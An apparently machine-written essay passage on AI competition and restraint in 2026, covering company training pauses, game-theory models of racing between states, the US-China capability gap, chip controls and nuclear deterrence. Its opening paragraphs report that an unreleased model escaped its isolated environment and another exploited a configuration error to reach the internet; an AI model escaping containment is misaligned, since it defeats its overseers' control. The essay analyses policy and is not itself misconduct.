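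Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment. Anthropic also paused some of its work during the year. In September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. Meta thought the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

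OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company also shelved a planned release, but by late November it had released a new flagship model.

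### What this conduct shows about competition

Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge looks like the effect that the models describe, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind. But the timing can't show why Anthropic made that decision. It might have concluded that the pledge was badly designed or that the danger was smaller than it had thought. Competitive pressure is also a convenient explanation for a company to give, because it shifts the blame to its rivals. Establishing the cause would require knowing what Anthropic would have done without a close competitor.

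The pauses show that companies can stop, at least briefly, despite competition. OpenAI stopped training its best models while several companies were trying to overtake it, and no law required it to. But a pause of 11 days sets a company back very little, and an escape is an unusually clear warning. The companies might behave differently if the danger were less visible or the necessary pause lasted a year.

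*Cooperating against Catastrophe* helps explain why the same companies might race at some times and pause at others. In its model, two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate, and a disaster would end both their profits. They race when the risk is low, but when it is high, the company in front pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. An accident could push companies from racing to pausing by raising their estimate of the risk, and they could start racing again once they thought they had fixed the problem. OpenAI's conduct fits this pattern, but it would fit equally well if the company ignored its rivals and simply stopped whenever its security failed.

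Competition may influence when a company resumes training more than whether it pauses. During its September pause, OpenAI used AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments, and it says it fixed the weaknesses they found before restarting. In a separate pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI decided for itself when it was ready to resume, while its competitors kept working. That doesn't prove it restarted too early, but a lead of a few weeks would make caution easier in such a decision.

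Public support for slowing down is weaker evidence than an actual pause, because a chief executive can endorse a slowdown without giving anything up. Some critics warn that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in front. Opposing a slowdown, as Meta did, doesn't prove carelessness, since a company might believe its own precautions are enough. Still, Hassabis and Amodei said they would prefer to slow down if everyone else did. If they meant it, competition is making their companies move faster than they think wise, and they don't slow down because they can't be sure their rivals would too.

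A pause by one company doesn't provide that assurance. In Gan's model, when one company slows to the pace of the common limit, its rivals slow only part of the way, so risk falls much less than if the limit applied to all of them. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies keep their best systems hidden for longer before release, because a company that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rivals notice. In *Racing to Ruin*, they model two companies, neither of which can restart after stopping, and find that both may race until disaster if neither can quickly see that the other has stopped, or if each thinks the other is likely to keep going whatever happens.

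Companies launched many models in October and November, which suggests that the calls for restraint had not ended the commercial contest. But launch dates don't show how carefully a company tested its product, and a company can release an existing system while it slows work on the next. Internal schedules would be better evidence, because they could show whether companies shorten safety tests when a rival is about to launch, and whether those with a comfortable lead use it to test for longer.

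## Whether a state gains by stopping

OpenAI could stop training for 11 days without losing its place in the market, but a state that gave up superintelligence for years while its rival continued might lose much more. The 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concerns how carefully competitors race, while in several newer models each state can choose whether to race at all. In nearly all of these newer models, stopping makes sense if the rival stops too and a disaster would be bad enough. They differ on whether a state should ever stop while its rival continues. This matters for national primacy because a leader that slows down to make its systems safe may be in that position.

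### Two RAND models

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two equally capable countries. Each can hold back, developing AGI at a baseline pace, or accelerate by spending less on reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, each country's payoff falls by *c* to account for the added danger, which includes loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

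Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25 percent. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent, and winning is worth 8 more than losing, so it gains 2. The general formula for this gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Whether the gain is worth having depends on *c*:

| Choice | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back (*c* = 1) | 6 | 3 |
| Accelerate (*c* = 1) | 7 | 5 |
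| Hold back (*c* = 3) | 6 | 1 |
| Accelerate (*c* = 3) | 5 | 3 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is 1 and a trust game when *c* is 3. In both versions, if the rival accelerates, a country's payoff is 2 higher if it accelerates too than if it holds back. Once the rival has accelerated, the country loses *c* whatever it does, so even an enormous *c* gives it no reason to stop.

A country does need less trust in its rival to hold back when the loss, *c*, is larger. With these payoffs, it should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than 2/*c*. That threshold is 67 percent when *c* is 3 and 10 percent when *c* is 20.

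Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round and earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. When *c* is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the countries choose only once, but with repeated rounds, holding back can be stable if it earns enough more than accelerating does before AGI. The extra earnings must be about 0.11 a round if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, 1 if the chance is 50 percent, and 4 if it is 80 percent. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI approaches. Caution may not earn more at all, since a faster developer may also have better products to sell.

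Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. This can deter acceleration when AGI is far off, provided that the countries are better off in the meantime if both are cautious than if both accelerate, and that each can detect cheating.

Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In Root's first game, the United States and China would have the most economic growth if they cooperated, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Rational states carry out sabotage in this game, whereas the strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues relies on threats of sabotage that states would rarely carry out. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or preemptive strikes to the game makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment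 and proliferation.

In one of the two RAND papers, repeated interaction between rivals can support restraint, while in the other it increases instability. This is possibly because repetition gives rivals more to lose by breaking a truce, but also more opportunities to harm each other.

### How bad a disaster would have to be

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* responds to a common argument against restraint, which it quotes from the writer Hunter Ash. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, and keep them to retaliate with. Ash argues that building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival succeeded. He thinks this makes restraint irrational unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent.

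The essay's model assigns a value of 0 to a world where nobody builds superintelligence. If a state wins safely, it gains *V* and its rival loses *V*. If control is lost, each loses *H*. If the chance of losing control is *q*, building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *qH*, so it is worse than joint restraint when *q* is greater than *V*/(*V* + *H*). Ash's 50 percent is the right threshold only if losing control is exactly as bad as winning is good. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

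That formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race. The essay concludes that fear of losing can never turn a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma. That is true in its model, but the fear still makes restraint harder. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20 percent and a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back when it is more than 44 percent confident that its rival will. If losing is five times that bad, it needs to be more than 71 percent confident. So a state that dreads foreign domination can agree that joint restraint would be best and still reasonably decide to race.

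According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10 percent or more, so by their own estimates an agreement could be stable. That depends, though, on how much they value winning. One reader objected that building superintelligence quickly might let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. A leader who hoped for that might take a risk that would be foolish for the country.

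Racing can also be unwise for purely selfish reasons. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that the competition isn't clearly an arms race, because going fast isn't clearly good even for the competitor who does it.

### When the catastrophe drops out of the decision

The grimmest result comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), which models the end of a race, when a state can either deploy AGI or let its rival deploy it first. The AGI works safely with probability *π*. If it does, the state that deployed first gets all of its value, *V*. If it doesn't, both states lose *D*. The state that deploys first also has to invest *I*.

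Deploying first is therefore worth *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and letting the rival go first is worth −(1 − *π*)*D*. The term for the disaster is the same in both, so it cancels when a state compares them. The state deploys if *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. For example, let *π* be 0.8, *V* be 100 and *I* be 10:

| Outcome | Value if *D* = 500 | Value if *D* = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
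| The state deploys first | −30 | −930 |
| Its rival deploys first | −100 | −1,000 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Making the disaster ten times worse doesn't change the 70-point advantage of going first. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for cases where a state deploys AGI even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had. A worse disaster makes this region larger. It covers values of *V* from 12.5 to 137.5 when *D* is 500, and extends to about 1,260 when *D* is 5,000. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that decides not to attack avoids the war, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

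A state has even more reason to race if it thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it expects its own AGI to be safe with 80 percent probability, but its rival's with only 70 percent. Going first is then better by 120 points when *D* is 500 and by 570 when *D* is 5,000, so the more the state fears disaster, the more reason it has to hurry. The case for national primacy rests on similar reasoning, which is especially dangerous if both states think they are the careful one.

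Tan suggests sharing the prize. In the example, a state would be willing to let its rival go first if the follower received at least 44 percent of the benefits. But the winner could break its promise to share, which is also a weakness of Aschenbrenner's deal with China. Another proposal is to make the first state deposit money that it would forfeit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2*D* to match the full harm to both states. Tan admits nobody could pay that much, though a smaller deposit would still help.

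Tan's comparison between leader and follower leaves out the table's last row, which changes the result considerably. If each state knew that the other would never deploy, neither would want to, since 0 is better than −30. The states are therefore in a trust game, and the size of the disaster affects how much trust they need. If a state can get there first by deploying, then when *D* is 500 it should wait if it is more than 70 percent confident that its rival will never deploy. When *D* is 5,000, 7 percent is enough. A worse disaster makes waiting more attractive unless the rival is certain to deploy.

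Tan assumes that the rival is certain to go ahead, because the race is already under way. The model by Abraham and colleagues covers the choice before a race begins, but gives the same result once a rival has accelerated. They disagree mostly about whether either the United States or China can still believe that the other would stop.

### A leader and a laggard

These models treat states as equal, so they can't show what a lead does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a case where one state starts ahead. Two of the paper's contributors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, and the paper hasn't gone through peer review. But its mathematics is easy to check, and not all its results favour a moratorium.

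| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ | The capability gap, which is 0 when the states are level |
| *W* | The winner's advantage, from 0 to 1; a safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W* |
| *C* | The cost of a disaster to each state, compared with a safe win worth 1; it can be greater than 1 |
| *σ* | Uncertainty; when it is high, the state that is ahead is less sure to win |
| *s* | The chance that the winner's system is safe: 1 if the winner paused, 0.85 if it raced |

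The 15 percent risk from racing is an estimate based on surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers. Between 38 and 51 percent of them saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/*σ*)). A state that races against a paused rival gains 1 − *s*, or 0.15, on the same scale as the capability gap. The expected payoff for state *i* against state *j* is:

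P(*i* wins) × [*sᵢ* − (1 − *sᵢ*)*C*] + P(*j* wins) × [*sⱼ*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *sⱼ*)*C*]

The first half is what the state expects from winning, and the second half is what it expects from losing. A disaster can happen in either case, and the risk of one depends only on how carefully the winner acted.

Roussel and colleagues work out how large *C* must be before a state prefers to pause. Let *L* be the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and let *b* be (1 − *s*)/*σ*. There are two thresholds:

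| What the rival does | The state pauses if *C* is at least |
|---|---|
| Pauses | *W*(1 − e⁻ᵇ)*L*/(1 − *s*) − 1 |
| Races | *sW*(eᵇ − 1)*L*/(1 − *s*) − 1 |

Both thresholds rise with *L*, so it takes a greater fear of disaster to make a laggard pause than to make a front-runner pause. The model has four possible outcomes, depending on where *C* falls for each state. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" both can keep pausing or both can keep racing, depending on what each expects the other to do. In "Subversion" the front-runner pauses and the laggard races.

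### A worked example

The figures below use the formulas above with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, so the winner takes everything and small leads matter a great deal. A safe loss is then worth 0, and *C* measures how much worse a disaster is than defeat. If *C* is 2, the drop from defeat to disaster is twice the drop from victory to defeat.

When the states are level, *L* is 0.5 and *b* is 1.5. The first threshold is 0.777 × 0.5/0.15 − 1, or about 1.6. The second is 0.85 × 3.482 × 0.5/0.15 − 1, or about 8.9. If *C* is below 1.6, both states race. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9, there are two stable outcomes, one where both race and one where both pause. If it is above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

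With a gap of 0.2, the front-runner has an 88 percent chance of winning if both race or both pause. It always pauses if the laggard does, and it pauses against a racing laggard once *C* is above about 1.4. The laggard races until *C* reaches about 3.6, even if the front-runner has paused. So both race when *C* is below 1.4, only the laggard races between 1.4 and 3.6, and both pause above 3.6.

A wider range of gaps shows something that the comparison between 0 and 0.2 hides:

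| Cost of disaster | No gap | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = 1 | Both race | Both race | Both race | Only laggard races |
| *C* = 2 | Both race or both pause | Both race | Only laggard races | Only laggard races |
| *C* = 3 | Both race or both pause | Both race or both pause | Only laggard races | Only laggard races |
| *C* = 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause |
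| *C* = 10 | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause |

When *C* is 2, two evenly matched states could trust each other enough to pause, but they could not if one led by 0.1. That lead is smaller than the 0.15 a state gains by cutting corners, so a laggard that races while the leader pauses has a 62 percent chance of overtaking it. The leader knows this and races too. If the lead is 0.2, the laggard's chance falls to 38 percent, and the leader would rather accept that risk than add to the danger by racing.

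The chance of disaster is 15 percent if both states race. If only the laggard races, disaster can happen only if it wins, so the chance is about 5.7 percent with a gap of 0.2 and 0.4 percent with a gap of 0.5.

### Why the two results conflict

In Tan's model, the size of the disaster doesn't affect whether a state should stop, but in Roussel and colleagues' model, a large enough disaster can make stopping worthwhile even when the rival races. The models differ in what happens to a state that stops. Tan's follower has lost whatever it does, and it faces the same chance of disaster whether it deploys first or lets its rival do so. In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing adds to the danger, and a paused state can still win. Because its win would be safe, pausing against an equal rival that races lowers the chance of disaster from 15 to about 12.3 percent. If *C* is large enough, that reduction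 is worth more to the state than the chance of victory it gives up.

This result depends on how Roussel and colleagues model a pause. They describe it as a temporary halt to development, but in their formula one of the states still wins when both pause. That is closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium. If a paused state stopped completely, its racing rival would be certain to win. Stopping would then not reduce the danger, and *C* would cancel, as *D* does in Tan's model.

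A real halt would also change the laggard's choice. When both states pause in the model, a laggard that is 0.2 behind will probably lose, so it gambles. If both stopped completely, it would keep its present position. Suppose each state values that position at 0.5, halfway between defeat and victory, and that a state racing alone would be sure to win. Racing alone would then be worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so joint restraint would be stable whenever *C* was above 2.3, whichever state was ahead. That threshold is lower than the 3.6 needed to stop the laggard from gambling in the original model. But a state that couldn't trust its rival would still race, however bad the disaster.

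The case for stopping alone is much stronger if an AI that isn't the most advanced can still escape control, a possibility Roussel and colleagues leave for later work. If each of two racing states had an independent 15 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 28 percent. If one state stopped, that would fall to 15 percent. With the same payoffs and two equal states, stopping would be worthwhile whenever *C* was above 2.8, even if the rival was certain to continue.

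### How a lead affects restraint

These models give some support to national primacy. When *C* is 5, two evenly matched states pause only if they trust each other, but a leader with a gap of 0.1 or more pauses even without trust. The laggard then pauses too, because trying recklessly to overtake the leader isn't worth the danger. A lead can therefore replace some of the trust and inspections that a treaty between equals would need.

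If the states fear disaster less (*C* is 2 or 3) and the gap is 0.2, the leader holds back but the laggard races, which endangers everyone. That is better than both racing, but worse than the joint restraint that evenly matched states could have reached. A state that starts level also has to pass through a narrow lead to reach a wide one. When *C* is 2, a narrow lead is the worst position, because both states are certain to race. This adds to the danger of a preventive attack, which is also greatest before the lead is wide.

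Tan similarly finds that a leader can slow down and work on safety if it can verify that its rival is far behind. But a laggard that learns the leader is close to success may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan calls this "breakout".

A laggard would be less likely to gamble if defeat were less terrible. In the formula used by Roussel and colleagues, halving *W* to 0.5 means that a laggard 0.2 behind stops gambling once *C* is above 1.3, instead of 3.6. An offer to make defeat less terrible would have to come before the laggard decided to gamble, which is another reason to prefer Amodei's timing to Aschenbrenner's.

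Supporters of primacy could reply that a leader with a decisive advantage would stop the laggard's project by force. The formulas above don't include this possibility. Using force would remove the gamble, but a laggard that expected it would have even more reason to hurry.

### Inputs that nobody can measure

The most important number, *C*, is a judgement about how much worse losing control of AI is than being dominated by a rival. A government that considers the two equally bad has a *C* of 0 when *W* is 1, and no experiment could prove its judgement wrong.

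The chance of disaster is a factual question on which researchers disagree enormously. If racing gave the same speed advantage but carried a 5 percent risk of disaster instead of 15 percent, a joint pause between equals would be stable only if *C* were above 6.8, rather than above 1.6.

The advantage in speed is an assumption. In the model, accepting a 15 percent risk is worth exactly 0.15 of capability, and there is no evidence that real systems follow this rule. But a wide lead helps, and a narrow one harms, depending on whether the lead is larger than what a rival could gain by cutting corners. A government with a six-month lead would need to know how many months its rival could save this way.

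Uncertainty matters almost as much. If *σ* rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the value of *C* above which two evenly matched states will each pause, whatever the other does, falls from 8.9 to 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But one of the two states always wins in their formula, so *σ* measures luck in the race, like the decisiveness of a race in the model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager. A state that doubted superintelligence was possible might have another reason to stop, which the formula doesn't include.

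Leaders act on their own estimates, and Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They cite a 2023 open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, that called for a six-month pause, and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity. Also in 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration about the risks of advanced AI at a summit in Britain, and several later founded safety institutes. This is good evidence that the subject has become respectable, but it doesn't show much about how governments would trade safety against power. Most of it also predates the Trump administration's pursuit of global AI dominance, and a poll of Americans is not evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

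The two governments also need to reach similar conclusions. Suppose they are level, and *C* is 5 for the United States but 1 for China. China races whatever the United States does. The United States would prefer a joint pause, but because China won't pause, it does better by racing too. If the United States were 0.2 ahead, it would pause even though China would keep racing. Neither government can observe the other's *C*, and one that wanted a better deal would have reason to pretend its own was low.

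## Whether a lead would be decisive and lasting

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state with a wide enough lead can hold back even without trust, but the model assumes the size of that lead. For national primacy to work in practice, the United States would have to get far ahead of China, stay ahead long enough to use its advantage, and turn that advantage into the power to stop dangerous AI projects elsewhere.

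### How far ahead the United States is

Researchers usually measure the lead by how long ago an American model first matched today's best Chinese one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this with an index that combines many tests into one score. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. For example, its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from a Chinese company.

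A related gap is the one between closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most Chinese companies release their best models openly, so this gap also indicates how soon a small group could get abilities that only the leading companies have now. Epoch AI measured the gap across its whole index in May 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer hacking estimate, from October.

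| Source | Models and tests | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average (from 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026), general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026), general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026), hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models in early 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
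| AISI | Open-weight models in mid-2026, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (October 2026), hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in 2025, so these models seem to have caught up somewhat in hacking. Epoch AI's October figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Measuring the gap in months can also be misleading when progress is uneven. The four-month delay in May corresponded to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, and closed models would need about seven months to gain that many at their average pace since late 2024.

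Some observers think the American lead has already gone. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in one set of tests of front-end coding (building what users see on a website). Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

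Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, however, when the British and American institutes tested it for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The best American models ran their own code on a target in about half their attempts, while Kimi K3 failed in all 41 of its attempts. A model can be close to the frontier in one skill and far behind in another, and hacking matters more than web design to a state that wants to dominate its rivals.

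Public tests may also make the trailing country look closer than it is. *How far behind are open models* compares them with private tests and finds that the public ones may understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference could come from outside companies running the open models badly. All these comparisons leave out systems that American companies have built but not released.

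The American lead is probably between six months and a year, but Aschenbrenner wants about two years. Nobody has established how much would be enough. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead was far enough and getting no clear answer. Without a clear answer, a government could keep widening its lead and never use any of that time for safety.

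### Copying and theft

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American work. It calls this learning "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding close behind another. Chinese developers can adopt methods that American companies have already proved, read their research, and train on the same specialised data once it is cheaper. If the estimate is right, the American lead would be well short of two years even if drafting stopped completely.

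One way to benefit from a competitor's lead is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has documented campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the weak hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model fit the accusation. A distilled model could well be weak on questions the original refuses to answer, but Moonshot may instead have put less work into the model's hacking ability.

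Developers can also learn from a rival's success without copying anything. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but the release showed that models do much better if they reason at length before answering. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson infer that the faster the United States moves, the sooner China will have comparable systems. This is likely when a released product reveals the discovery, but a company could choose not to release its system.

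Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips. Both depend on expensive factories and on know-how that engineers acquire only through practice. An AI lead based on chips might therefore last longer than one based on algorithms.

Theft could end a lead much faster than distillation could, because a spy who copied a finished model would give China the leader's best system at once. China would still need enough chips to run it. Arbel and Tokson think models in private companies' networked data centres are easier to steal than nuclear secrets in government facilities. A longer lead also gives spies more time and a more valuable target.

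Suppose China saves six months by learning from released American models, and American companies start keeping each new model private for an extra six months while they test it. Chinese companies would then have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China. A modest lead might therefore allow more safety work than its length suggests, unless China gets the unreleased models by espionage.

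### What chip controls have achieved

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. American officials wanted to limit China's military use of AI and keep it from building the large computing clusters that frontier models require. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States now has about 16 times China's AI computing power. The controls are only one reason for this gap, since American companies also have far more money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

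A 16-fold advantage in computing has produced a lead of only six or seven months. This is partly because of drafting, and partly because each further improvement in a model requires several times as much computing as the last. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings. If each doubling brings roughly the same improvement, the United States could give up half its computing power and still keep three of the four, so ChinaTalk expects limits on computing to shorten the lead less than one might think. But the same arithmetic makes a lead hard to widen, because going from four doublings to eight would require 256 times China's computing power.

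It is unclear how much the controls have slowed China. Chinese models have stayed between 4 and 14 months behind since 2023, which could mean that the controls failed to widen the gap or that they stopped China from closing it. The shortage of chips has also pushed Chinese developers to use them more efficiently, and smugglers still bring in American ones. But the pressure may be growing. In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls, China's own immature chips and a crackdown on distillation.

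American policy has not always aimed for the widest possible gap. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the American government taking 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips but much more powerful than the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with export controls. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. How much the sales would shrink the American lead depends on how many chips China gets. If it got enough to double its computing power, the American advantage would fall from four doublings to three.

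### Whether a small lead could grow quickly

Six months could be enough if AI began to speed up its own development, because the leader might make years of progress before its rival started. Scores on Epoch AI's index have recently risen by 14 points a year, so a six-month delay amounts to 7 points. If progress became ten times faster, the same delay would amount to 70 points, almost three times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

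For acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement must lead to another at least as large. Suppose AI's help with research produces a first gain of 10 points, and each later gain is *k* times the one before. If *k* is 0.5, the total gain approaches 20 points. If *k* is 0.9, it approaches 100, and if *k* is 1 or more, it grows without limit. So even a feedback loop that eventually dies out could give the leader a very large advantage.

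Progress has sped up once in recent years and has been steady since. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when the best score on the index began to grow 90 percent faster. Developers turned to reasoning models at roughly that time, which suggests that a new way of training explains the speed-up better than AI doing research. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, whereas a strong feedback loop should make the line curve upwards. But AI may already be helping researchers a great deal while the work gets harder at the same rate. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

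Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would give anyone a lasting lead. Returns usually diminish as a technology develops, and they expect progress to be limited by hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, some of which China can expand faster than the United States. They also think rivals would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves. But until then, only the leader's systems would be improving themselves, and a leader that wanted to dominate could act during that period. A bid for primacy depends more on how long that period lasts than on whether the lead is permanent.

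### Disarming a nuclear power

To impose its rules on China by force, the leading country would have to overcome China's nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do this by finding submarines and shooting down missiles. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that countermeasures would defeat both methods.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Suppose the rival has 100 hidden launchers and the leader has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The leader would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. Raising the chance for each launcher to 99.9 percent would raise the overall chance to 90 percent, which still leaves a 10 percent chance of nuclear retaliation. Because the leader could never rehearse the attack under real conditions,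 Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds. The rival could also worsen the leader's odds by adding decoys.

A worried rival government could protect its command system from hacking by cutting it off more thoroughly from outside networks and securing its orders with random codes printed on paper. Fearon also expects any disruption to the system to be temporary, so the leading country would have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow the rival's government before the system recovered.

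A missile shield would have to stop nearly every missile, including those that change course unpredictably. A rival could also avoid using missiles by smuggling small bombs into the leading country's territory or releasing underwater drones near its ports. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, they could move to inland waters such as Lake Baikal or Lake Superior.

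Economic superiority wouldn't overcome nuclear deterrence either. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard for anyone to invade. Fearon compares earlier wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent.

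All this depends on the rival having time to respond. Fearon points out that new weapons take time to build, which would apply to sensors and interceptors. Decoys and paper codes are probably quicker to produce than a shield over a continent, so a rival a few months behind could protect itself against most of what the leader might build. But if research and production sped up as much as Aschenbrenner expects, the rival might run out of time. Fearon also admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. He acknowledges too that states might protect their deterrents in dangerous ways, such as building missiles that need no contact with their commanders after launch.

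The leading country could sabotage Chinese data centres and bet that China wouldn't risk nuclear war over them. But if it wanted a single security order, it would be trying to stop China from ever catching up, and China would have much more reason to risk nuclear war to avoid being kept behind permanently than to protect one project.

### No finish line short of conquest

The space race ended when astronauts landed on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no such endpoint, because a rival that comes second can keep working and build a comparable system later. They see only three ways to make a military lead permanent. The leader could conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it from then on, or threaten annihilation until the rival accepts permanent subordination. They think politicians who talk about winning the race should say openly whether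 they mean any of these.

Under Aschenbrenner's proposed deal, China would accept limits on AI because it had already lost, which makes the deal a milder version of the third option. Even if the threat never had to be carried out, as his supporters can argue, it would have to remain believable for as long as anyone could still build superintelligence. The leading country would also have to check that China was complying, which would require much of the chip tracking and inspection that a treaty needs, but in a country that had submitted under threat.

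A lead can give a country time for alignment research even if no country can ever win the race outright. This is a reason to want a lead, but a much weaker reason to try to stop everyone else.

### What would support an early bid

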